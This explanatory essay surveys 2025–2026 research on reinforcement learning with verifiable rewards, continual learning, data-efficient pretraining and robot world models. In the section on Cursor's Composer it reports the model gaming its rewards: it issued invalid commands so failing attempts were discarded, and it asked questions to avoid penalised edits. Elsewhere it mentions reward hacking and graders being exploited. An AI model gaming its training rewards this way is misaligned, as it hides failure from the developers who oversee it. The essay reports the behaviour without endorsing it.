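Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied combinations more directly in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. Their model could already predict what various operations did to a string of text. Reinforcement learning enabled it to predict the result of combinations it had not practised, including longer ones. Next-token training on the same data did not produce this ability.

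*OMEGA* (2025) reported nearly the opposite for mathematics. After reinforcement learning on separate skills, models often scored above 69% on each skill but mostly failed problems that needed two at once. The results probably differ because Yuan and colleagues' model had trained on combinations and these models had not. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation, finding that training on single skills may not carry over to combinations, while training on combinations also improves the single skills.

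*Composition-RL* (2026) applied this to ordinary mathematics problems by joining them in pairs, so that solving the second problem required the answer to the first. Earlier mathematics models had failed on such chains. After reinforcement learning on pairs, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 69% of chains of three, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%.

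Other experiments show that the results of reinforcement learning depend on what the model can already do. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model to solve disguised arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or both. The model that knew both methods learned through reinforcement learning which one suited each puzzle, and its accuracy reached at least 95%. Models that knew only one method levelled off at about 50–60% and never found the other. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), accuracy on chains of four text operations stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone, because correct attempts were too rare to learn from. A model that had first had supervised practice on combinations started at about 40%, and reinforcement learning raised its accuracy to about 50%.

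Studies of the networks' internals disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that 13 internal features linked to reasoning emerged during training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the model's output probabilities but not how it represents arithmetic errors.

The 2026 work narrows the dispute but does not fully settle it. Reinforcement learning can build procedures that the base model almost never produces, but the base model must already have the parts of those procedures and at least occasionally solve some of the training problems. Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they provide little evidence about the limit for the largest models.

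### Tasks without a checkable answer

RLVR needs a program that can check whether an answer is correct, and for most work no such program exists. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that dependable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing. If another model assigns the reward instead, the model in training may learn to score highly without doing the task well, which is called reward hacking.

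DeepSeek's own results suggest that practice on checkable problems carries over only weakly to other tasks. It trained the full DeepSeek-R1 in several stages. A stage of reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning raised the model's AIME score from 59% to 74%, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of everyday requests, rose only from 50% to 56%.

In the final stage, DeepSeek added rewards from a model trained on 66,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and the AlpacaEval score rose from 62% to 88%. It used these rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek's previous model had judged the pairs, and a language model also grades AlpacaEval, so some of the gain may reflect how language models grade answers rather than how people would.

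Researchers have since tried to make such rewards harder to exploit. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) points out that an open-ended answer can be good in several ways and can meet only part of a request, so a single pass-or-fail mark discards useful information. A rubric keeps more of it by splitting quality into separate criteria, which for a letter of complaint might include giving the date of purchase and staying polite. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes an experiment in which combining rubric rewards for open-ended questions with automatic checks on problems with definite answers worked better than using either alone.

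*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses rubrics to score answers to questions about images. Software checks every criterion it can, and a language model judges the rest. This precaution matters more in training than in testing because a model in training learns to exploit any systematic scoring mistake, while a misapplied rubric only adds noise to a test score.

*SARL* (2026) uses no judge and instead rewards the structure of the model's reasoning. The model's score on WildBench, a test of open-ended requests, rose from 29.9 to 40.3. This is surprising because the reward doesn't depend on the quality of the answer. But a language model grades WildBench, so the training may partly have taught a style that such graders score highly.

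These experiments extend reinforcement learning to tasks that software or another model can at least partly judge. They don't address tasks such as learning one editor's taste, where feedback is also scarce.

### How large a change this was

RLVR looks incremental because it keeps the network and its pretraining, and depends on both. An untrained network would almost never write a correct answer, so it would have nothing to learn from. Yue and colleagues contrast this with AlphaGo Zero, which could learn the board game Go from scratch because Go offers far fewer possible moves than language does.

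RLVR can be seen as a larger break because it rewards a model for correct answers however it reaches them, so human writing no longer sets an obvious limit on what the model can do. The model also produces its own training material, and much of the compute goes into generating its attempts at problems. Guo and colleagues expect machines trained this way to surpass people on tasks that a program can check.

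The first reading is still better because RLVR adds a second training objective without replacing the original one. Neither side of the pass@k dispute supports the claim that networks trained to predict text can't reason. If RLVR only improves existing abilities, the base model could already reason, though unreliably, and if it creates new ones, a network of the same design can acquire them.

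## Experiments on learning and remembering after training

Developers stop training a model when they release it, whereas a new employee learns much of the job after being hired. This is probably the gap that critics most often say will take a new idea to close. However, most of the remedies researchers have tested are fairly small changes, and one company already retrains a coding model on its users' reactions, sometimes several times a day.

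### What an employee learns on the job

Patel's complaint came from using models himself. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours building tools for his podcast and rated the models 5 out of 10 at jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking clips. His human editors also made mistakes at first, but they noticed what the audience liked and got better. The models improved within a session, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. When he wrote an essay with one, its early suggestions were bad, but they became good after he rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result.

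The complaint covers three abilities: storing facts, such as a client's new address; acquiring skills, such as editing videos to that client's taste; and staying able to learn, which researchers call plasticity. Written notes store facts well but convey skills poorly. Retraining can teach skills, but it may damage older ones and reduce plasticity.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied below Patel's essay that people and AI systems differ only in degree in how they learn on the job. People seem to notice when something at work goes well or badly and adjust, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Greenblatt thought AI systems do this worse because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, and that both weaknesses were shrinking. He also expected that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would handle Patel's podcast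 tasks, but nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product.

### Why new training erases old abilities

Suppose a network has only two weights, u and v, and its output for an input (a, b) is ua + vb. Its old task is to output 1 for the input (1, 0), which it does with u = 1 and v = 0. A new task requires an output of 0 for the input (1, 1), where the network currently gives 1. Because both inputs are 1, gradient descent lowers both weights by the same amount and ends at u = 0.5 and v = −0.5. The network now gives the correct output for the new task, but its output for the old task has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

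The network could have solved both tasks with u = 1 and v = −1. Training didn't find that setting because it measured only the error on the new task. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* explains that training on a new task changes the weights to reduce that task's error, without any constraint to preserve performance on the old one. In a large network, many tasks share the same weights, so learning a new task can worsen performance on many others.

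Making a network's weights harder to change protects old abilities but slows new learning. Researchers have called this trade-off the stability–plasticity dilemma since the 1980s. A network can also lose plasticity as a side effect of long training on one task, if its weights become so specialized that it barely improves when trained on another.

### Notes and long context

The simplest remedy is to give the model more text in its context without changing its weights. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in about 2 million tokens, roughly 25 novels. The software around the model can also summarize the context when it fills up and search a store of past notes. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects that scaling such systems will produce "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free".

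Models are also getting better at using notes. Earlier models mentioned them when they weren't relevant. The forum post *When Memories Get Good* describes a test in which Claude ignored an irrelevant note about apples, but Kimi K2.5 always mentioned it. The post predicts that this kind of "prosaic" continual learning will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

Patel objects that a summary leaves out things whose importance nobody has spelled out. He found that Claude Code sometimes undid an optimization they had worked hard on together because the summary omitted the reason for it. A better summary would fix that case but not the problem in his saxophone example, and much of what a video editor knows is probably just as hard to put into words.

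### Replay, adapters and smaller updates

The obvious way to preserve old abilities when the weights change is replay, which mixes old training material with the new. In the two-weight example, training on both tasks together leads to u = 1 and v = −1. Replay works, and developers rely on it, but they have to keep the old material and train on it again, which takes more storage and computation as the tasks accumulate.

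Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If W is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the adapted model uses

W + BA

where B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. The two small tables contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Removing them restores the original model exactly. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which is fine for changing a recipe but won't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Successive tasks also need either separate adapters, and a way to choose among them, or a shared one that can itself forget.

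A sparse update changes only a few of the existing weights. Some networks contain memory layers, which are large tables of slots, and each token uses only a few of them. Sparse memory fine-tuning trains only the slots that the new material uses. In the two-weight example, gradient descent on a new input of (0, 1) would have changed only v, and the old answer would have stayed correct. The method therefore works best when old and new material use different slots, and it suits separate facts better than a skill that draws on much of what the model knows.

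Another approach lets all the weights change but keeps the model's behaviour close to what it was. Reinforcement learning already does this to some extent, because the model learns from its own attempts, which were likely under the old weights. In self-distillation, the model produces probabilities with a worked example in its context, then trains to produce similar ones without the example. This moves information from the example into the weights while changing little else. Chan's *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* proposes a further reason for combining learning in context with learning in the weights, which is that a model that can infer its task from context can make more targeted changes to its weights.

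### Weights that change while the model reads

Fast-updating memory layers are one form of test-time training. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes another, TTT-E2E, which updates parts of the model by next-token prediction as the model reads, so a long document doesn't have to stay in the context. But some versions restore the original weights after each input, so they help with long documents but retain nothing for the next session.

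Titans, a Google design from December 2024, attaches a small memory network to a larger model whose weights stay frozen. For each piece of text, the system computes a key k and a value v, much as attention does, and trains the memory M to return v when given k. Leaving out a term that carries over part of the previous step, the update is

M ← (1 − α)M − η∇‖M(k) − v‖²

Here η sets how fast the memory learns, and α sets how fast it forgets. If the memory already predicts v well, the error is small and the memory barely changes, while a surprising input changes it a lot. The largest Titans model in the original experiments had 760 million parameters.

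Nested Learning extends this to several speeds. Some layers update after every short stretch of text and others much less often, so that recent information can gradually be stored in the slower weights. Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) present it in *Introducing Nested Learning* as a way to reduce "or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. In one experiment, models had to learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in the context. An ordinary model largely lost the first language when given the second. A version with three update speeds translated almost as well as a model that had only one language to learn.

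HOPE, the main model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, but it has only 760 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the idea was not new and that such designs are "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He pointed out that people still have to feed the model neatly packaged data, and that parallel learning systems make it hard to find the cause of a mistake. Behrouz doubted that the method would be enough. The language experiment is evidence that the method reduces forgetting, but it doesn't show that a model can learn a job from messy experience, which is what Liu has in mind.

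Behrouz and Mirrokni have since added a sleep phase, during which the model consolidates recent memories. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) tests this consolidation on long documents, new categories introduced in sequence, and the pair of new languages. The method is still confined to research.

### Fast-Slow Training

A smaller change combines written instructions with ordinary reinforcement learning. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning, Fast and Slow* that training goes wrong when a model has to store every lesson in its weights, including lessons that matter for only one task. Their method, Fast-Slow Training, puts some of those lessons in the prompt. They presented the work at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

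Training alternates between improving prompts, the fast part, and updating the model's weights, the slow part. First, a separate language model reads attempts by the model being trained, including any error messages, and writes criticisms and improved prompts. The software keeps four or eight prompts that work best on different problems. Reinforcement learning then updates the weights six times while the model works from those prompts.

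Most of the experiments used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The baseline in the comparison below is reinforcement learning alone. Each ceiling is the accuracy a method would approach with more training, according to a fitted curve.

| Task | Reduction in training steps | Ceiling, reinforcement learning alone | Ceiling, Fast-Slow Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting what a program outputs | 3.0 times | 43.0% | 47.4% |
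| Mathematics | 1.4 times | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| Checking claims against several documents | 3.0 times | 17.3% | 25.0% |

The savings are in updates to the weights and don't include the compute used to improve the prompts. How much the prompts contribute depends on the task. On claim checking, the trained weights with the original prompt scored 11.6%, the original weights with the improved prompts scored 10.6%, and the trained weights with the improved prompts scored 21.2%. In mathematics, nearly all the gain came from the weights.

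Tiwari and colleagues also measured how far the trained model's probabilities drifted from the base model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p_trained(y) log(p_trained(y) / p_base(y))

The sum runs over possible outputs y, and the result is zero if the two models behave identically. At the same accuracy, models trained with Fast-Slow Training drifted up to 70% less. Earlier work found that models that drift further tend to forget more. However, the two methods scored about the same on tests from other domains, so the direct evidence that Fast-Slow Training reduces forgetting is weaker than the drift figures suggest.

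The evidence on plasticity is stronger. A model first trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning alone failed to learn claim checking. Its accuracy fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there. After Fast-Slow Training on mathematics, the model learned claim checking about as well as one with no earlier training. When physics came first, the gap between the two methods was much smaller, 24.2% against 19.9%.

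In a longer run, the task changed every 200 steps, from claim checking to program outputs to physics. On program outputs, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy from 18.5% to a peak of 21.1%, while Fast-Slow Training reached 39.8%.

These are large effects from a change that doesn't alter the architecture. But the model made many attempts at each kind of task, and a program scored nearly all of them, which is far more feedback than anyone gets from an employer. The method also requires a developer to run a training cluster, so a user can't teach the model this way in conversation.

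### A test of competence over time

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on different tasks, each suited to the method in question. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight of them on one model, Qwen3-8B without a chain of thought, as tasks and facts change. Write R(i, j) for the model's accuracy on stage j after it has trained on stages 1 to i, with R(0, j) for the untrained starting point. For K stages, two averages summarize the result:

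backward transfer = average of R(K, k) − R(k, k), for k from 1 to K − 1

forward transfer = average of R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k), for k from 2 to K

Backward transfer is negative if the model forgets. Forward transfer is positive if earlier stages have made the model better at later ones before it trains on them.

In one experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about financial reports, then to answer biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA, the prompt-improving method used in Fast-Slow Training, raised the finance score by almost 40% during the finance stage, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after the biology stage. Only self-distillation left all three scores at or above their starting points.

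In other experiments, the task stayed the same while the world changed. The model had to learn facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, from November 2025 to February 2026, without losing its knowledge of unchanged facts. It also had to use a company's annual report to predict whether the company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days, training on one year of reports at a time from 2015 to 2020. The Wikipedia scores below measure overlap with the right answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and one point is 0.01.

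| Method | What it changes | Wikipedia facts | Share prices in later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Prompt | Best on changed facts (0.24), but stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 | Accuracy fell |
| Self-distillation (SDFT) | All weights | Stable facts fell from 0.30 to 0.15 | Accuracy rose to about 62% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | All weights | Changed facts up 1.6 points on average, without a matching loss on stable ones | Accuracy fell |
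| Cartridges | Small added component | Changed facts down 0.8 points on average, stable facts mostly kept | Steady at about 55–58% |
| In-place test-time training | Some weights, reset after each input | Little change | No better than at the start |

No method did well on everything. Self-distillation, the best at keeping unrelated skills, was among the worst at revising beliefs, probably because it pulls the model towards what it believed before. Reinforcement learning coped better with changed facts but picked up noise from share prices, where a good analysis often gets a bad result. (The 62% for self-distillation deserves some caution, because few later years were left to test by that point.)

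The most realistic experiment had an agent carry out chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A playbook of notes from earlier attempts raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. An 8-billion-parameter model had failed every chain longer than one step, and training it on a stronger model's successes raised its success rate to 40.0% on three-step chains and 6.7% on ten-step chains. The second result is somewhat less relevant to learning on the job, because an employee usually can't rely on a stronger colleague having recorded every solution.

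Results from a single small model can't show how larger ones would compare. But they suggest that storing facts, revising them and acquiring skills require different updates, so a combination of methods may work better than any one alone. Fast-Slow Training is an early example. It combines GEPA, which forgets quickly when used alone, with reinforcement learning, which alone loses plasticity.

### A product that learns from its users

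At least one company already updates the weights of a widely used product in response to how people use it. Cursor makes a code editor with its own model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company collects billions of tokens of users' interactions, turns their reactions into rewards and updates all the weights. The company then tests the new version for regressions and releases it, as often as every five hours. In a trial with Composer 1.5, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

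Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. The software discarded any attempt that contained an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Later it avoided risky edits by asking the user questions instead, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor's engineers noticed both behaviors and changed the rewards.

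This is a kind of continual learning, and it uses standard reinforcement learning on a conventional network. But everyone gets the same new version, so the model learns what programmers in general like rather than what any one of them prefers. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organizations. Cursor has also relied on other companies' pretraining. According to Cursor, the later Composer 2.5 starts from Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5, though Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives Composer 2.5's size as 1.04 trillion parameters, so a company can work with a large model without pretraining one itself.

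The developers of the leading general models have reasons to be more careful. If a model learned from every conversation, malicious users could teach it to be racist, as Transformer points out. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that earlier safety tests might no longer apply after a model changes. Personalizing models would also require storing and running different weights for different users, which is expensive. These obstacles could keep continual learning out of products even if researchers solved the technical problem.

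### Whether forgetting is still the main problem

Andrew Lampinen, who works on AI and cognitive science, thinks the field spent decades on the wrong problems. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), he argues that researchers studied forgetting in small networks, sometimes with only a few layers, and that large pretrained networks forget much less. In wider networks, the updates for different tasks overlap less, like the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the two-weight example. The network also often keeps the older knowledge internally, and retraining its last layer can recover it.

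Lampinen's best evidence is that developers already train models in several very different stages, which wouldn't work if each stage wiped out the one before. But developers arrange those stages carefully, often mix in older data and limit how far the model may drift, and a deployed model wouldn't have those safeguards. Transformer also reports some evidence that larger language models forget more, and Qwen3-8B's failure to learn claim checking after mathematics shows that plasticity can still collapse in a pretrained model. Lampinen is probably right that scale has made the problem milder, but he doesn't claim it has gone away.

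The remaining gap, in his view, is cumulative learning. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the old ones better after learning it. Language models have learned a huge number of tasks, yet they don't reliably learn a new field as quickly as that experience should allow. The gap is partly in how much data they need, and partly in whether a lesson from one session makes the next lesson easier.

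Lampinen sees two ways forward. One is to combine existing parts so that the model writes notes, retrieves them when they are useful and later trains on them. Cost and engineering may be all that prevents this from working, in which case incremental changes would be enough. The other is to remove the sharp boundary between what a model learns in its context and what it learns in its weights, since brains change on every timescale from milliseconds to a lifetime. Titans and HOPE attempt this, so far at small sizes.

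### The prediction for 2026 and what would count as success

In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Patel expected only that the laboratories would release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, which would be progress but fall short of the human level.

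The stronger prediction looks wrong. In late October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed language models as "largely static", with a fixed knowledge cutoff and no way to acquire lasting abilities. The year did bring progress of the kind Patel described, in Cursor's product and in research such as Fast-Slow Training. Amodei's vaguer claim could still prove right, because the year's most useful results came from modest changes, but none of those changes has produced a model that learns a job as a person does.

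Patel's video editor is a good basis for a test. A general model would work at one job for six months with the occasional, rather vague feedback a new colleague gets. Nobody would prepare training data for it or tell it when the task had changed. By the end, it should do new assignments about as well as a person with the same experience, and clearly better than a fresh copy of itself. It should still pass the tests it passed at the start and learn a second job at least as quickly as the fresh copy. A model that did all this using notes, with its weights frozen, should also pass.

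## Experiments on learning from less data and on understanding the physical world

A video editor can learn a client's taste from a few dozen edits and comments, whereas developers train language models on trillions of words. The editor also knows how objects fall, spill and fit together, which text describes only in part. Critics suspect that people have a better way of learning, and that models won't gain either ability by predicting more text. Researchers have tested how much incremental changes can help when the amount of training text is fixed. They have also trained other models on video and robot movements.

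### The size of the data gap

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model pretrained on more than 32 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion words. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) estimates that a child hears around 100 million words by the age of 13, though *Once Upon a Time* (2025) allows for up to a billion. The model therefore gets 25,000 to 250,000 times as many words as a child.

How much more data language models need than children depends a great deal on what one tests. A large language model learns more facts and programming languages than any 13-year-old, so comparing grammar alone is fairer. Children reach adult-like grammar by five, after hearing about 50 million words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). Small language models pick up much basic grammar from their first 10 million words, but even with nearly 100 million they do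 little better than chance at forming questions. *Baby Scale* (2026), which trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard, found acceptable progress on grammar and slower progress on meaning and knowledge of the world.

Driving gives a similar ratio. Florida requires learners to log 50 supervised hours, according to Transformer. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 1,500 miles. Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million miles on roads, over 130,000 times as many, plus billions in simulation. But a teenager who starts driving lessons has already spent years judging distances and watching traffic.

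Evolution may also have done some of the learning in advance. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so it can't store much experience, but it could supply a good learning procedure and a sense of what to pay attention to. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone told Transformer that people may just be "better at learning the things that are relevant in the human world". If pretraining plays the role of evolution, the right comparison is between how quickly a person and a pretrained model learn something new, and models can often learn from a few examples in a prompt. But they don't retain those examples afterwards, and evolution passes on far less information than pretraining does.

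Word counts also leave out that children see and touch what people are talking about, and that adults respond to what children say, as *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* notes. The size of a training set can also understate how much text a model processes, if the model reads the same text many times.

Children also seem to get better at learning as they go. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted a statistical model to parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, in which the odds that a child of age t says a given word are proportional to t^κ. If every hour of speech counted equally, κ would be 1, and the odds would rise by 10% between 20 and 22 months. Frank's lowest estimate of κ for five groups of children was 10.6, which means the odds at 22 months are 2.7 times those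 at 20 months. Small language models trained on speech to children had a κ of around 1 and so showed no such acceleration.

The evidence is a statistical fit, not an experiment, and part of the children's acceleration may come from maturing memory and speech. But children may also use the words they know to work out new ones. Frank suggests that language models might acquire this skill by practicing learning itself, as Lake and Baroni's network did with invented languages.

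### Getting more out of the same text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (*Pre-training under infinite compute*, 2025) argue that developers will soon have to use text more efficiently, because the compute used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year while the supply of web text grows only about 3%. They trained models on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. Repeating the text or enlarging the model helped at first, but then the model began to memorize the text and its predictions on new text got worse.

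One remedy was stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so that a pattern survives only if the data keeps reinforcing it. Developers usually set it to 0.1, but the best value for the largest networks was 3.2. With this setting, performance kept improving as networks grew. Kim and colleagues also trained ensembles, which are groups of networks that start from different random weights, and averaged their predictions. Each network tends to learn different patterns in the text, so the averaged prediction is better than those of the individual networks.

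An ensemble of five networks, each with 1.4 billion parameters, did as well as standard training would with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size raises that figure to 5.17 times. Running many networks takes a lot of computation, but one small network trained partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight kept 83% of that ensemble's benefit.

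The same study reports needing 17.5 times less data for further training on mathematics. An ensemble of eight networks trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, while a single network trained on 73 billion averaged 39.2%. But the single network used older settings, and about half of the ensemble's improvement over those settings came from using smaller batches and repeating the data, which a single network can also do.

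Slowrun, a public challenge, sets a similar problem with 100 million tokens. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) train a network in short cycles, saving a copy at the end of each and then sharply raising the learning rate so that the next copy differs. They also train most copies to match the previous copy's probabilities, and a final step sets each copy's weight in the combined prediction. After 960 passes through the text, the combination was 12.9 times as data-efficient as the challenge's reference model on prediction error, and 16 times on question-answering tests. Eight separately trained networks had already reached about 10 times, so most of the saving came from familiar techniques. The combination still answered only 49% of questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of grade-school science unrelated to ARC-AGI.

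Diffusion language models looked like a larger change. They learn by restoring hidden words, and different words are hidden on each pass over the same text. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* that these models overtake ordinary ones when both train on the same limited text for long enough. A diffusion model trained on many repetitions of 1 billion tokens scored over 56% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likely continuation of a passage. Guessing gives 25%. Adding noise to an ordinary model's training improved its performance, but not enough to match the diffusion model.

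*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) disputes this. It attributes most of the advantage to randomly hiding tokens, and finds that ordinary models do as well or better when trained with weight decay and similar random omissions. The work by Kim and colleagues makes this view more plausible, because if the usual weight decay is 30 times too weak for repeated data, an ordinary model with the usual settings is easy to beat.

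Other contests limit the training text to roughly the number of words a child hears. BabyLM allows 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the model that won the 10-million-word language-task ranking in 2025 learned by restoring hidden words, and that the choice of which words to hide was adjusted during training. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with a standard architecture won a Chinese version after also being trained to predict each character's pronunciation. These changes are modest, and none has produced a model that learns language as well as a child does from the same number of words.

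A 13-fold reduction in data would close only part of the gap between a frontier model and a child, which is 10,000- to 100,000-fold. The reduction may also be smaller at larger scales. Kim and colleagues extrapolated that theirs would persist, but their largest experiments used 1.6 billion tokens, and DeepSeek-V4 trained on 20,000 times as many. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that repeated and paraphrased text becomes less useful as models and datasets grow. However, developers long had plenty of fresh text and little reason to look for ways to use less data, so some easy ones may remain.

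### Predicting features instead of pixels

JEPA, LeCun's alternative, learns from video by predicting features, which are vectors that an encoder network computes from the video. These features can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. A network trained to predict every pixel will use much of its capacity on such details.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a team that included LeCun, trained such a system on more than a million hours of internet video. Their software cuts each clip into patches and hides some of them. An encoder E computes features for the visible part x. A predictor P takes those features and the positions of the hidden patches, and predicts the features of what is missing. The training error, counted over the hidden patches, is

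error = ‖P(E(x)) − E′(y)‖

Here y is the complete clip and E′ is a copy of the encoder whose weights are a running average of E's. Training adjusts E and P directly but not E′, because otherwise the encoder could bring the error to zero by giving every clip the same features.

To control a robot, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a second network to predict how the encoder's features will change after a given action. They trained it on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and a record of the arm's movements. The user supplies a picture of the goal. The planning software samples hundreds of possible actions, uses the network to predict the result of each, and keeps those whose predicted features are closest to the goal's. It samples again near the best ones, and after several rounds the arm carries out the chosen action. The software then plans again from the new camera image.

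Assran and colleagues tested this in two laboratories that don't appear in the training data, with 20 trials per task. Using V-JEPA 2, the arm moved a cup to a new place in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. Octo, a robot model that imitates demonstrations, succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box. When the task was just to grasp the box, V-JEPA 2 succeeded in only 25% of trials. The researchers had to try several camera positions before one worked well, and they split the moving task into stages, with a picture for each.

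They compared planning with features to planning with pixels by testing V-JEPA 2 against Cosmos, a video generator they had fine-tuned on the same robot data. Cosmos took 4 minutes to plan each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and did worse at handling objects. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, cites further work suggesting that features are more useful for choosing actions when a network learns them by prediction rather than by reconstructing pixels.

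### World models inside ordinary networks

A network that predicts raw data may still form a world model if it needs one to predict well. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They reported that the network's internal activity came to represent the board, and that the network used this representation to choose moves. Representing the board takes more than remembering common sequences, because a single move can flip many discs and the list doesn't record which.

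A later study, also described by Transformer, trained transformers on driving directions in New York City. They predicted the next turn almost perfectly, yet their implied map of the city contained nonsensical routes and physically impossible streets. An unexpected detour would probably expose these flaws. The result may differ from the Othello one because legal moves in Othello depend on the exact board, while a network can predict most turns in ordinary journeys from fragments of a map. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence of a coherent world model.

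Developers no longer train large models on text alone. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a model trained on 48 trillion tokens, 22 trillion of them in a stage that included images, video and audio. Some companies also train models that generate interactive scenes. Google's Genie 3 turns a written description into a photorealistic place that a user or an AI agent can explore. According to Transformer, each place stays usable for only a few minutes and allows little beyond walking and jumping. World Labs, which makes a similar model, says such systems show "what a viewer would see, not what is".

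### What robots can do in 2026

Many current robot controllers are vision-language-action models. Developers take a pretrained model that handles images and text, and fine-tune it on demonstrations so that it outputs movements. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, tested two of these, π0-FAST and π0.5, alongside a much larger successor to V-JEPA 2's robot model. The figures are success rates on a real arm:

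| Model | How the user gives the goal | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |

The comparison is uneven because a picture of the finished task contains more information than an instruction, and the models were trained differently, but the failures are still informative. π0.5 did best on the hardest task but never completed the lift. Zholus and colleagues suggest that this is because its robot data consists mostly of picking and placing, and verbs such as "lift" are rare in it. If so, the model had not learned to treat lifting as the first half of picking and placing, which it could already do. That would be much the same failure to recombine familiar parts that SCAN revealed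 in small networks.

RoboJEPA improved steadily with scale. The researchers fitted a curve for its prediction error L as a function of training compute C,

L = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

to models of up to 2 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the errors of the models with 4 and 8 billion. In simulated kitchens, abilities appeared in a regular order as compute increased: moving the arm to a position, then holding an object while moving, then reaching around an obstacle, and finally pushing an object to a target. The curve also suggests that the models are close to the best they can do with the present data and training method.

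LeCun's complaint about accumulating errors also applied to his own architecture. RoboJEPA plans several steps ahead by feeding its predictions back in as inputs. Versions trained to do this for only two steps did poorly at reaching around an obstacle, and the larger ones often did no better than the smaller ones. Training for ten steps in the last phase, with some sharper images, made performance improve with scale again. It also lowered the fitted curve's estimate of unavoidable error.

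RoboJEPA learned from 6,692 hours of recordings from 12 kinds of robot, and Octo's pretraining used about 800,000 demonstrations. A child who is awake 12 hours a day reaches 6,692 waking hours at about 18 months. By that age, most children can pick up a cup and put it somewhere else far more reliably than any model in the table. The tasks were also short and used a single arm. In an unfamiliar home, a robot would have to find the dishes, cope with clutter and carry on after mistakes.

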